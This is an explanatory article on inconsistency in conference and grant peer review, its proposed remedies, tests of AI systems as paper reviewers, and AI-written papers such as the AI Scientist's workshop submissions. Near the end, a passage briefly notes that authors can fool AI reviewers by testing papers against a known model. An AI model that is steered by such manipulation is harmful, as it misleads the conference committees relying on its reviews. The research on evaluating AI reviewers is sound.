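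The preprint also doesn't settle whether reviewing has become less consistent as conferences have grown. ICLR's submissions increased about 24-fold over the period. If every simulated committee has two reviewers, disagreement rises by 0.62 percentage points a year, but about two-thirds of that rise comes from leaving withdrawn papers out of the simulation. By 2025, authors were withdrawing a quarter of submissions, mostly weak papers that both committees would have rejected. With the actual number of reviewers, which went from three to four in 2021, the rise is 0.25 points a year and could easily be chance. A trend would have to be at least 0.6 or 0.7 points a year to show up reliably in nine yearly figures.

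*Paper Copilot* (2025) measured how well a paper's average score predicted the decision at ICLR over the same years. Decisions became harder to predict as the conference grew, then suddenly much easier in 2025, probably because area chairs had 11,672 submissions to get through and relied more on the averages. That would reduce the randomness that area chairs add, but not the randomness in the scores.

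Huang's estimates are exploratory. He wrote the analysis plan after he began fitting the models, and he made several important choices after seeing results, including which comparison with the 2021 experiment to treat as the main one. He says so in the preprint and plans to register predictions for ICLR 2026 before analysing that year's data.

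## Attempts to make review more consistent

The two NeurIPS experiments measured inconsistency but did not try to reduce it. Conferences, journals and funders have tried several remedies, most of them meant to make decisions depend less on who happens to review a submission.

### More reviewers

When two committees reject about half of each other's accepted papers, the obvious response is to add reviewers to each committee. The Spearman-Brown formula, R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), predicts the reliability R of the average of n reviewers' scores from the reliability r of a single reviewer. With r between 0.26 and 0.32, as the 2021 scores imply, a committee needs roughly 19 to 26 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.9.

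The table shows how adding reviewers would change decisions if r is 0.29, scores follow a bell curve and each committee accepts the 22.7% of papers with the highest average scores. The last column gives the number of reviews each of NeurIPS's 20,518 reviewers would have had to write, on average, to cover its 21,575 submissions in 2025.

| Reviewers per paper | Reliability of the average score | Disagreement rate | Flip rate | Reviews each person would write |
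|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.55 | 23% | 51% | 3 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 19% | 41% | 6 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 14% | 31% | 13 |
| 22 | 0.90 | 11% | 24% | 23 |

With three reviewers per paper, the model nearly reproduces the 2021 results. With 22, each committee would still reject about a quarter of the papers the other accepted, and getting that many reviews per paper is impractical.

Six reviewers per paper is more realistic, and most NeurIPS papers had that many in 2016. Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, explain that the organisers found enough reviewers by asking authors to volunteer. Many of the volunteers were doctoral students, but their scores were about as biased and variable as those of invited reviewers. Reviewers also disagreed less than in 2015, but that comparison is weak because the organisers had changed the rating scale. No second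 committee reviewed the papers, so it is unclear whether decisions had become more repeatable.

Evidence from grant panels offers some support for the formula. In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) used scores from Australian medical research panels to estimate the costs and benefits of changing panel size. *What makes an effective grants peer reviewer?* reports that Graves and colleagues found larger panels more reliable.

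### Discussion

Discussion among reviewers takes less work than adding reviewers, because the people involved have already read the paper. Most of the grant reviewers surveyed in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020) thought discussion had helped to clarify differences of opinion. But there is little evidence that it makes decisions more repeatable.

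Discussion brought the members of each mock NIH panel into agreement, but it may have reduced agreement between panels. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) report that agreement between panels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.231 before the meetings to −0.052 afterwards.

One application, called Molloy by the researchers, shows how this can happen. On the NIH scale, 1 is the best score and 9 the worst. Two panels each gave Molloy an average of 3.0 before meeting. In one of them, all three assigned reviewers announced a 4 after the discussion. The chair remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very favorable score, and all three changed to 5. The other panel's average stayed at 3.0. Pier and colleagues counted 71 moments when reviewers justified a score or challenged someone else's, and they think each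 panel was working out its own idea of what the numbers meant.

The fall in agreement may be partly an artefact, because panels discussed only the applications that had scored in their better half. The final scores therefore cover a narrower range, which lowers alpha. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, warn against judging peer review by agreement on top-quality proposals alone. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores rose from 0.7 points before discussion to 1.3 after, an increase just short of statistical significance. This comparison may also exaggerate the change, because panels that had all put an application in their better half were bound to start fairly close together. The safer conclusion is that discussion did not bring the panels closer.

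Other studies agree with that weaker claim. Pier and colleagues cite an experiment by Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) that randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which assessed the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland. Discussion did not improve reliability there either. *Examining the value added by committee discussion in the review of applications* (Obrecht, Tibelius and D'Aloisio, 2007) found that discussion in fellowship committees made the results no fairer or more effective than the scores from before the meeting. Discussion also hardly brought the two NeurIPS committees closer to agreement in 2021.

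How reviewers change their scores helps to explain this. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) analysed 3,870 reviews from ACL 2018, a large computational linguistics conference. After reading the authors' replies and the other reviews, 3,377 reviewers kept their scores, 245 raised them and 248 lowered them. Those who raised their scores had started at an average of 2.65 on a six-point scale, and those who lowered them at 4.17, so both groups moved towards the middle. The best predictors of a change were the reviewer's own first score and its distance from the other reviewers' scores, while the authors' replies made only a small difference. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) also found that co-reviewers' ratings were among the strongest predictors of changes at ICLR.

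Gao and colleagues discuss reviewers' tendency to move their scores towards each other's as conformity bias. But a reviewer whose score is far from the others is also more likely to have missed something, so moving towards them can be sensible. In either case, if reviewers simply move towards the average of their first scores, that average stays about the same. The reviewers then agree more with each other, but their committee's decision is no closer to the one another committee would make.

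A worse possibility is that whoever speaks first sways the others. Area chairs start discussions in different ways, so this would add randomness. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested for this effect in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, using 1,544 ICML 2020 papers that looked borderline and had divided their reviewers. For a random half, they asked the most favorable reviewer to open the discussion and the least favorable to join later. They reversed the order for the rest and did not tell the reviewers about the experiment.

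The requests worked, since the reviewers who spoke first had given an average score of 4.03 in the group meant to open favorably and 2.76 in the other. The conference accepted 21% of the papers with a favorable opening and 25% of those with an unfavorable one, the opposite of what herding would produce. The difference could be due to chance, but its 95% interval includes an advantage of at most about one percentage point from a favorable opening. Reviewers had already put their opinions in writing, which may have protected them from herding. In both groups, the standard deviation of a paper's scores fell by about 0.2 points, while the average score changed by 0.01.

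### Narrower questions

Some journals avoid part of the disagreement between reviewers by not asking them how important a paper is. *PLOS ONE*, which covers all the sciences, asks whether the work is technically sound. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) asks whether the evidence supports the paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested.

These questions are easier to check. If authors claim that a method works on images in general but tested it only on photographs of animals, a reviewer can point this out, and the authors can run more tests or narrow the claim. Authors have no comparable way to answer the complaint that their paper isn't important enough. A journal without a quota also doesn't have to rank sound papers against each other, the task on which conference committees disagree most.

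Reviewing only for soundness still requires much judgment, though. Gao and colleagues classified about 300 criticisms from the ACL reviews, leaving out technical weaknesses. About 28% concerned evaluation and analysis, such as missing comparisons with other methods, while 8% concerned novelty and 5% motivation. Reviewers for a soundness-only journal would therefore still make many of the usual criticisms, and they would still have to decide how many comparisons are enough. They would also have to find errors, and the *BMJ* reviewers found about a third of the planted major errors, which concerned soundness.

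A conference can keep all its criteria but have reviewers score each one separately. In 2016, NeurIPS replaced its single score with separate scores for technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity, partly so that area chairs could steer discussions towards facts. But according to the rubric given by Shah and colleagues, a 3 on any of these meant "Poster level (top 30% submissions)". A reviewer scoring a proof's technical quality therefore still had to guess how it compared with more than 2,400 other papers, almost none of which they had read.

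Soundness-only review also doesn't show which sound papers deserve attention. Hiring committees and readers with little time still have to choose between papers, and may fall back on citation counts or the authors' reputations. A TMLR paper can now reach the NeurIPS conference without going through its main review, and 64 of the 88 papers in the journal track that NeurIPS (2026) announced for this December are from TMLR.

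### Lotteries for borderline proposals

When reviewers can't tell which of several proposals is better, a funder can choose among them at random. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists several funders that set a minimum quality threshold and choose at random among the proposals above it, including the European Research Council, the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council. It objects that a proposal just over the threshold can win funding ahead of one that is clearly better.

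The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a lottery only for proposals near the funding line. A statistical model estimates each proposal's expected rank and an interval that reflects the uncertainty (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021, *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*). Proposals of similar quality whose intervals overlap the provisional funding line go into the lottery.

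The benefit of lotteries that funders cite most clearly is that they save panels time. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) quotes the UK Metascience Unit, a government team that studies how research works, as explaining that panels spend less time on similar applications because panellists can "agree to disagree". Several funders gave the same reason for adopting lotteries. Supporters also hope lotteries will reduce favoritism and lead to more risky research, but saving panel time is not evidence that lotteries fund better work.

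Lotteries don't make decisions more repeatable. If a funder drew 50 winners from a pool of 100 proposals and then drew again, the two draws would disagree on about 50 proposals. Two panels that agreed even slightly more than chance would disagree on fewer. The advantage of a lottery is that the funder admits that chance decided, and reviewers' prejudices can't affect who wins within the pool.

USENIX Security, a computer security conference, used the same idea in 2025 to choose which accepted papers got long oral presentations. NeurIPS would probably lose little by doing the same, since its two committees in 2021 agreed on orals and spotlights only slightly more than chance would predict.

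Noisy scores still determine who enters the lottery, however. Goldberg and colleagues give an example with eight proposals and two awards. The best proposal wins outright, and the next two each have a 1/2 chance of the other award. If one reviewer raises a fourth proposal's score by a point, it joins the lottery and its chance rises from 0 to 1/3, while the other two proposals' chances fall to 1/3. In data from ICLR, NeurIPS and the Swiss funder, they found that changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance of selection by more than 0.3.

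They suggest letting the probability rise steadily with the score. If u is a proposal's score, its chance of selection is

p = wu + b

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The funder chooses the slope w, then sets b so that the probabilities add up to the number of awards. With w = 2 and b = −0.6, a proposal scoring 0.4 has a 20% chance and one scoring 0.7 has an 80% chance. A flatter slope makes each review matter less but gives more awards to low-scoring proposals, while a steep slope comes close to ordinary ranking.

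### Growth, and the case for starting again

Conferences are trying these remedies while submissions multiply. NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014 and almost 13 times as many in 2025. In *Position*, Wei, Holt and colleagues (2026) report that ICML submissions grew from 6,538 in 2023 to 9,653 in 2024. They call for AI assistance for reviewers because they think the number of qualified reviewers can't keep up. Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, puts ICML's 2026 total at over 33,000 in a blog post, *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*.

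The number of NeurIPS reviewers has kept pace with submissions, partly because conferences recruit reviewers from among their authors. There were 0.88 reviewers per submission in 2014, 1.34 in 2016 and 0.95 in 2025. Coordination is harder to scale. In 2016 the organisers pointed out that the two program chairs would have to read about 150 papers even if they decided only the hardest 5% of cases. In 2025, the hardest 5% would have been more than 1,000 papers.

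About 1,700 area chairs now make the decisions on NeurIPS papers, and they may apply different standards. For 2026, the conference planned to give each area chair papers from a single subject where possible. It also planned to hold forums before the submission deadline so that area chairs could agree on standards for their fields.

Recht thinks this kind of repair is hopeless without a "dramatic teardown". Programme committees used to be small groups that met in person and discussed every paper. In his view they have become bureaucracies, and each new rule makes reviewing more mechanical and so easier to hand to a language model. He describes ICML's accepted papers as a random subset of the submissions.

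Recht goes further than the evidence supports. Both NeurIPS experiments found kappas of about 0.35, which is poor but well above what a lottery would produce. His point about rules is stronger, since extra procedures take up reviewers' time and few organisers have tested whether theirs improve decisions. But he offers little to replace the current system beyond hoping that something better will emerge on its own. A young researcher trained in India replied to his post that NeurIPS and ICML papers are treated there as high honours, and that calling them meaningless felt like having a door slammed in their face. People without a famous university or supervisor would lose the most if this weak signal of quality disappeared and nothing replaced it.

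### Consistent and wrong

Even perfectly consistent review could produce wrong decisions. The R in the Spearman-Brown formula is the expected correlation between the average scores of two committees drawn from the same community, and it does not measure how well those scores reflect merit. Suppose that half of the variation that reviewers share reflects merit and the other half reflects a common preference for fashionable subjects. With three reviewers and r = 0.29, a committee's average score would have a correlation of 0.52 with merit. Using 22 reviewers would raise reliability from 0.55 to 0.90, but the correlation with merit only to 0.67. No number of reviewers could raise it above 0.71.

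Lotteries and soundness-only review can only partly reduce the influence of reviewers' shared tastes. A lottery can't help proposals that never entered the pool because of those tastes, and reviewers who judge only soundness may still share blind spots about what is sound.

Slides from NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025) list several such biases that remain when reviewers can't see the authors' names, including biases towards positive results and decorative mathematics. They also describe a randomised trial in which people rated either an original review or a version that the researchers had padded with useless text. The padded reviews scored higher, at 4.29 against 3.73 on a seven-point scale.

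Some attempts to make review more consistent could strengthen a shared bias. If the area chairs in one field agree on a standard that undervalues an unfamiliar kind of work, their decisions will become more alike, and a consistency experiment will show an improvement.

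## AI systems as reviewers, 2023 to 2026

Conferences that can't find enough reviewers have a reason to try language models, which can read a paper in minutes. Researchers began testing the idea seriously in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early studies. One found that GPT-4 was better at narrow tasks with clear answers, such as finding errors, than at judging a whole paper. The other found that its reviews were as fluent as human ones but had less depth and originality.

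Models have improved a great deal since then, but it is hard to say how much better they have become at reviewing, because many tests score them against human verdicts, which are noisy.

### The noise ceiling

Even a program that judged papers perfectly would not exactly match a committee's average scores. Each average includes the personal opinions of the three or four people who happened to review the paper, and a program cannot work out those opinions by reading the paper.

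Let R be the reliability of the committee's average score, as in the Spearman-Brown formula. Then

observed correlation = true correlation × √R

where the true correlation is between the program's scores and the quality that reviewers see in common. The true correlation can't be more than 1, so the observed one can't be more than √R. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and it applies to any rating that people disagree about. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives it for ratings of speech quality and shows that its square estimates the correlation between two rounds of ratings. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses the same limit for human ratings in research on meaning.

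A consistency experiment directly measures R, the correlation between two committees' scores for the same papers. At NeurIPS in 2021, the committees' final average scores correlated at 0.586, so a judge who perfectly measured the quality that both committees' scores reflect would have correlated with either committee at √0.586, or about 0.77. A program whose scores correlated with one committee's at 0.6 would have predicted that committee's scores slightly better than the other committee did.

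Accuracy at predicting decisions is even harder to interpret. If scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepts 22.7% of papers, a perfect judge would match about 83% of one committee's decisions. The second committee in 2021 matched 77%, the same share as a program that rejected every paper would have matched.

The ceiling limits how closely a program can agree with reviewers, whether or not their shared opinions reflect merit. Suppose again that half of reviewers' shared opinion reflects merit and half reflects a preference for fashionable subjects. A program that copied both would reach 0.77, while a perfect judge of merit alone would reach only 0.54 and look like the worse reviewer.

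### Scores compared with reviewers' scores

*LLM-REVal* (2025) tested a language model on 100 submissions to ICLR 2025 and found a correlation of 0.50 with the human scores. The sample contained 50 rejected papers with scores from 1 to 4 and 50 accepted papers with scores from 6 to 9. It left out the papers in the middle, which are the hardest to rank, and this raises the correlation, the opposite of what restriction of range does. The result seems close to what a second committee would achieve, but the model had an easier task.

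*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) reports a more careful test of AIPR, a commercial product that scores manuscripts out of 100. Georgantas founded and runs the company, but he published his hypotheses before comparing any score with an outcome. The sample was 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, of which the conference had rejected 150 and accepted 100 as posters and 50 as oral presentations. The model's training data ended before ICLR released its decisions, so the model could not have memorised them.

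The program gave a random accepted paper a higher score than a random rejected one 82% of the time. A version using a stronger model, GPT-5.4, did so 87% of the time on 100 of the papers. Under the bell-curve model that fits NeurIPS 2021, a second committee's average scores would do so just under 80% of the time, and a perfect judge's about 88%. The program therefore seems to predict decisions about as well as another group of reviewers would. But a third of the accepted papers in the sample were orals, a far larger share than at any conference, and orals are easier to tell from rejected papers. ICLR's reviewers may also be more consistent than those at NeurIPS.

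The score was most useful for finding weak papers. ICLR had rejected 90% of the papers in the lowest-scoring fifth, compared with half of the whole sample and 18% of the highest-scoring fifth. Georgantas recommends using the score only to mark weak submissions for a second look. He worries most about weak papers with high scores, which tended to be competently written papers that reviewers had rejected because the contribution was too small or because of a defect that a program could find only by running an experiment or rederiving a proof.

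A one-paragraph prompt asking GPT-5.4 how good the paper was did almost as well as the full product (80% against 87%), and the difference could be due to chance. But when Georgantas ran each program repeatedly on ten papers, a paper's score typically varied by 0.7 points with the product and 2.8 with the short prompt. He concludes that current models are intelligent enough for the task but lack reliability.

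That conclusion is too strong. The scores are steady partly because the product gives most papers similar ones. In the 100-paper sample, the lowest score was 58 and the highest for an oral paper was 83. A program that gave every paper 70 would be perfectly steady. Georgantas acknowledges the clustering and argues that a stable score is easier for reviewers to use, but steadiness between runs doesn't make the score more valid.

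Models also tend to give higher scores than human reviewers. In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 rated papers 1.46 points higher on average. A conference could subtract a constant error like this, and it does not affect correlations. A bigger problem is a model that gives almost every paper a high score. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) gave 165 submissions to ICLR 2026 to two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B. Their average scores ranged only from 7.0 to 8.1 across all groups of papers, including rejected ones, while the human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8.

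A model's decision on a paper may also have little to do with its written review. In *Beyond Final Decisions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write a summary, a critique and suggestions before deciding whether to accept a paper, and the decisions did not consistently follow from the text. Most of the detailed analysis used a small, older model, so newer ones may do better. Area chairs rely on a review's arguments more than its score, and a score that predicts decisions well doesn't show that those arguments are good.

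The reviews used to score AI reviewers may soon contain the opinions of AI models. The noise ceiling assumes that a program's errors are independent of the reviewers' errors. If reviewers use similar programs, that assumption fails, and a program could score well partly by agreeing with those programs. Georgantas cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI text, that AI wrote about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews in full.

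### Errors planted in papers

The noise ceiling does not apply when researchers plant errors in a paper, because they know what a reviewer should find. The largest such test came from AAAI, whose 2026 conference gave every paper an AI review. For *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) used a language model to insert errors into papers from the previous year's conference, producing 783 altered papers with one error each. They then used another model to check whether each AI review had identified the error.

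A model given a single prompt asking for a review found 43% of the errors, while AAAI's system found 64%. AAAI's system checks separately for problems with a paper's story, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance, and it can run code and search the web. It then criticises and revises its draft review. The full system found 76% of errors in correctness and 75% in evaluation, but only 45% in significance. The stage that checks significance had found 53%, so the system lost some of those errors when it put the final review together.

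In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93.

| Test | Planted errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues, AAAI papers | 783 | 43% with one prompt, 64% with the full system |
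| Litvak, psychology papers | 100 | 30% to 71% by single systems, 93% by all together |
| Alharbi, ICLR submissions | 145 | 12%, or 22% with an instruction to verify |

The tests used different models and errors, so the table can't rank the systems, but it does show how much the choice of system matters. The models Alharbi tested missed most of the errors even when told to check, and half of the reviews they wrote from text alone described figures they hadn't been given.

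In tests, human reviewers have missed most planted errors. The *BMJ*'s reviewers found about a third of the major ones, and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites a test at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. The best AI systems probably find more such errors than a typical volunteer reviewer does, although neither Biswas and colleagues nor Litvak gave human reviewers the same papers.

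The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, where he had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This makes sense, because a wrong number can contradict something else in the paper, but a reviewer can't notice an omission without knowing what should be there, such as an explanation of why some participants dropped out.

Detection rates also don't account for false alarms. A reviewer who listed 50 possible problems with every paper would find many planted errors but be nearly useless to an area chair. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the AAAI benchmark counts only whether a review caught the planted error. Someone with the relevant expertise has to check an AI reviewer's other criticisms to find out how many are right.

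### Forty-five scientists grade the reviews

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, studied the reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, most from *Nature Communications*. They divided the original human reviews into single criticisms and had three AI models review the same manuscripts. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each could read the supplementary files and code, search the web except for the publisher's site, and make at most five criticisms per paper.

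Then 45 scientists from matching fields spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms. They judged whether each criticism was correct and rated the significance of the correct ones as 0, 1 or 2. For those rated 1 or 2, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Finally, they chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Average significance | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
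|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92% | 1.39 | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79% | 1.30 | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 1.61 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 1.53 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 1.56 | 50% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms mattered more. By the combined measure in the last column, GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer, and the other two models scored within the margin of error of that reviewer. The graders noted 16 recurring weaknesses that human reviewers did not share. Three of them accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: not knowing the methods customary in a subfield, losing track of material spread over long files, and treating minor issues as serious.

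The comparison probably favors the AI reviewers. The limit of five criticisms, which Kim and colleagues describe as a stricter bar for AI, is an advantage on percentage measures because a reviewer restricted to five points leaves out the weaker ones. Human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms, including typos and small requests. In total, the best human reviewers made 544 criticisms that met all three standards, about twice the 259 from GPT-5.2 on nearly the same papers, though they also gave authors more to ignore. The graders evidently also knew which reviews came from AI, since they had to name the AI reviewers that matched the human ones. Because all the papers were eventually published, the study can't show whether an AI reviewer would have rejected a bad one.

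The study also had a second scientist grade 908 of the criticisms to test how often experts agree. The two graders agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, and on how significant it was 59.9% of the time. This suggests that correctness is easier to judge than significance.

Much of the gap in agreement between correctness and significance comes from the scales. Correctness had two possible answers and significance had three, and graders called nearly nine in ten criticisms correct. Two graders answering at random, but giving each answer as often as the real graders did, would agree about 80% of the time on correctness and about 42% on significance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is nearly the same for both, at 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance.

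Kim and colleagues prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which gives 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance. When most answers are the same, AC1 assumes much less agreement by chance than kappa does, about 20% for correctness compared with 80%. Their preference is reasonable, because kappa can understate graders' reliability when nearly every item deserves the same answer. But the percentages imply that when one expert judged a criticism incorrect, the second agreed only about a third of the time, so a single expert would be little help to an area chair deciding which criticisms to disregard. Some of the disagreement may come from the definition of correctness, which also required a criticism to be clearly stated.

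Researchers increasingly use models to grade reviews, and the noise ceiling also applies there. For *PaperCritic* (2026), three experts graded the soundness, relevance and severity of 226 points from reviews of seven ICLR submissions. A model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other (0.624 versus 0.597), but the experts' own agreement was only moderate.

### What happened when conferences used AI

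In late 2024, ICLR ran the first large trial of LLM feedback on reviews at a working conference, using the reviews for its 2025 meeting. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, built a system that read reviews instead of papers and suggested how to make the reviews clearer. It gave feedback on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews, half of the total. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a reviewer wrote that a paper's narrow focus made it unsuitable for ICLR, and the system suggested explaining which aspects didn't fit.

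Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, lengthening them by an average of 80 words. Reviewers in the feedback group were also more likely to change their scores after the authors replied. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, evaluators who didn't know which reviews had changed found the revised ones more informative. This is good evidence that the feedback improved the writing of reviews, but a clearly explained judgment can still be mistaken. Chen and colleagues surveyed and interviewed reviewers from the trial and found that they welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgment.

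For its 2026 conference, AAAI added one AI review, labelled as such, to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. Generating the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with credits. The AI reviews contained no scores and replaced no human reviewer. Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses about individual reviews, 2,009 of them about AI reviews.

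Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But they also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Overall, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among committee members, 47% thought the AI review had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% thought it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in written comments was that AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact badly, which fits the system's weak results on planted errors of significance.

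The survey measured people's opinions of the reviews, not the reviews' accuracy. It was voluntary, and authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, for nearly 23,000 papers. Respondents knew which reviews came from AI. The AI reviews were longer than readers wanted, but people tend to rate padded reviews more highly, so length may have raised their scores on some criteria, such as thoroughness. Most questionnaires about human reviews came from authors, while most about AI reviews came from committee members. This could distort the overall comparison, although authors preferred AI reviews by a wider margin than committee members did.

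Other conferences have restricted reviewers' use of AI. In 2025, CVPR banned reviewers from using language models to write or translate any part of a review, and those who broke the rule risked having their own submissions rejected. ICML also banned their use that year. For 2026, ICML had a conservative policy that prohibited all use of language models and a permissive one that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. Authors required the conservative policy for 29% of main-track papers.

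*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports an experiment that randomly assigned these policies to some of the papers and reviewers. Acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) and average scores (3.31 and 3.32) were nearly the same under both policies. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier research that found higher scores in AI-assisted reviews, but it was observational, and reviewers who choose to use AI may already be more generous.

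The near-zero effect is the effect of assigning reviewers to a policy, and many reviewers broke the policy they were assigned. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses from reviewers and area chairs, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% reported using one, and 36.5% admitted at least one use that the policy did not allow. The true shares may be higher, since respondents had to admit breaking the rules. Pangram's software classified 52% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37% under the permissive policy. Detectors often mistake polished human writing for AI text, so the other 48% is not a reliable estimate of how many reviews broke the ban. ICML found several hundred reviews that clearly involved prohibited use of a language model, and it rejected submissions by reviewers it caught.

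Equal averages also don't show that the two policies led to the same decisions. If AI assistance made reviewers rate polished papers higher and unusual ones lower, different papers would get in, but the acceptance rate and average score could stay the same. To detect this, ICML would have had to review the same papers under both policies and compare the decisions.

Two more experiments are under way. For each paper, NeurIPS is randomly assigning its volunteer reviewers to work unassisted, to use a language model freely or to use one with structured guidance. Area chairs will assess the reviews without knowing how each was written. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes a comparison of how useful and accurate AI reviews are at EMNLP, a language technology conference. No results from either experiment appear to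 have been published yet.

### Why AI reviewers can share the same error

When three human reviewers independently raise the same objection, an area chair has some reason to take it more seriously. Three copies of one model provide much less evidence, because they have the same training and parameters and differ only in the random choices made while generating text. Averaging their scores reduces the effect of those random choices but not the bias the copies share.

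The steadiness Georgantas measured shows how this could mislead a conference. If two committees consisted of copies of his program, they would seldom disagree, so a consistency experiment would show almost perfect reliability even if the program's decisions were poor.

Using different AI systems as reviewers helps only partly, because their misses are correlated. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and recorded which ones each system found. The correlation between two systems' results ranged from 0.2 to 0.54 among six systems and averaged 0.39 across a larger set of ten. These are also the correlations between their misses, since a reviewer should have found every planted error.

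If two reviewers each find 60% of the errors in a paper and their misses are unrelated, together they will find 84%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.39, they will find about 75%. Two copies that always miss the same errors will find no more than one copy alone. This is why Litvak's systems did so much better together than the best one did alone, and why a conference that wants several AI reviews of each paper should get them from different systems.

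Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in the criticisms themselves, even though each of their three models came from a different company. They compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. Two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of these comparisons, and two human reviewers did so in about 3%. Part of the gap is due to length, since two long lists produce many more comparisons than two short ones. After adjusting for length, an AI's criticism was roughly three times as likely to appear in another AI's review as a human's criticism was to appear in another human's.

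Overlap among AI reviewers can mean that they all found the paper's main problem. Human reviewers had also raised 74% of the AI reviewers' points. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI reviewer would reduce diversity only slightly, since one AI reviewer covered 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms and another human covered 26%. Replacing all the human reviewers would reduce it more, since three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the points the human reviewers made.

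Evidence from real conferences is weaker. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared the text of 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews and found that fully AI-generated reviews of different papers resembled each other more than other reviews did. The difference in average similarity was small (0.486 against 0.467) and may reflect style more than judgment. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026), which used papers from four conferences, gives a clearer example of a shared preference. Human reviewers often skip the appendix, which NeurIPS does not require them to read. If AI reviewers concentrate on it, authors who document their work thoroughly will give them more to criticise, and adding more AI reviewers with the same habit would make this worse.

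Authors can also game AI reviewers. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, *Science News*, 2026) describes the problem, and some respondents to the AAAI survey worried that authors would write to please the AI instead of doing better science. Human reviewers have weaknesses too, but authors rarely know who their reviewers will be. If a conference used one model for every paper, authors could test their papers on it before submitting, and whatever worked once would probably work again.

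## AI systems as authors of research, 2024 to 2026

Language models now write papers as well as review them, and several developers have sent such papers to conferences to show that their systems can do research. The strength of an acceptance as evidence of that ability depends on the venue's standards and on how many papers the developer generated before choosing one to submit.

### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

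The best documented case is the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners. The first version, in 2024, needed people to write its starting code, but the second needs only a broad topic. It proposes ideas, drops those too close to published work, writes and debugs the code, tries many variations of each experiment and writes up the best ones as a paper.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025 on ideas that had not worked (*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, 2026). Workshops are small meetings attached to a conference, and most of their papers report preliminary results. The organisers agreed to the test. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones.

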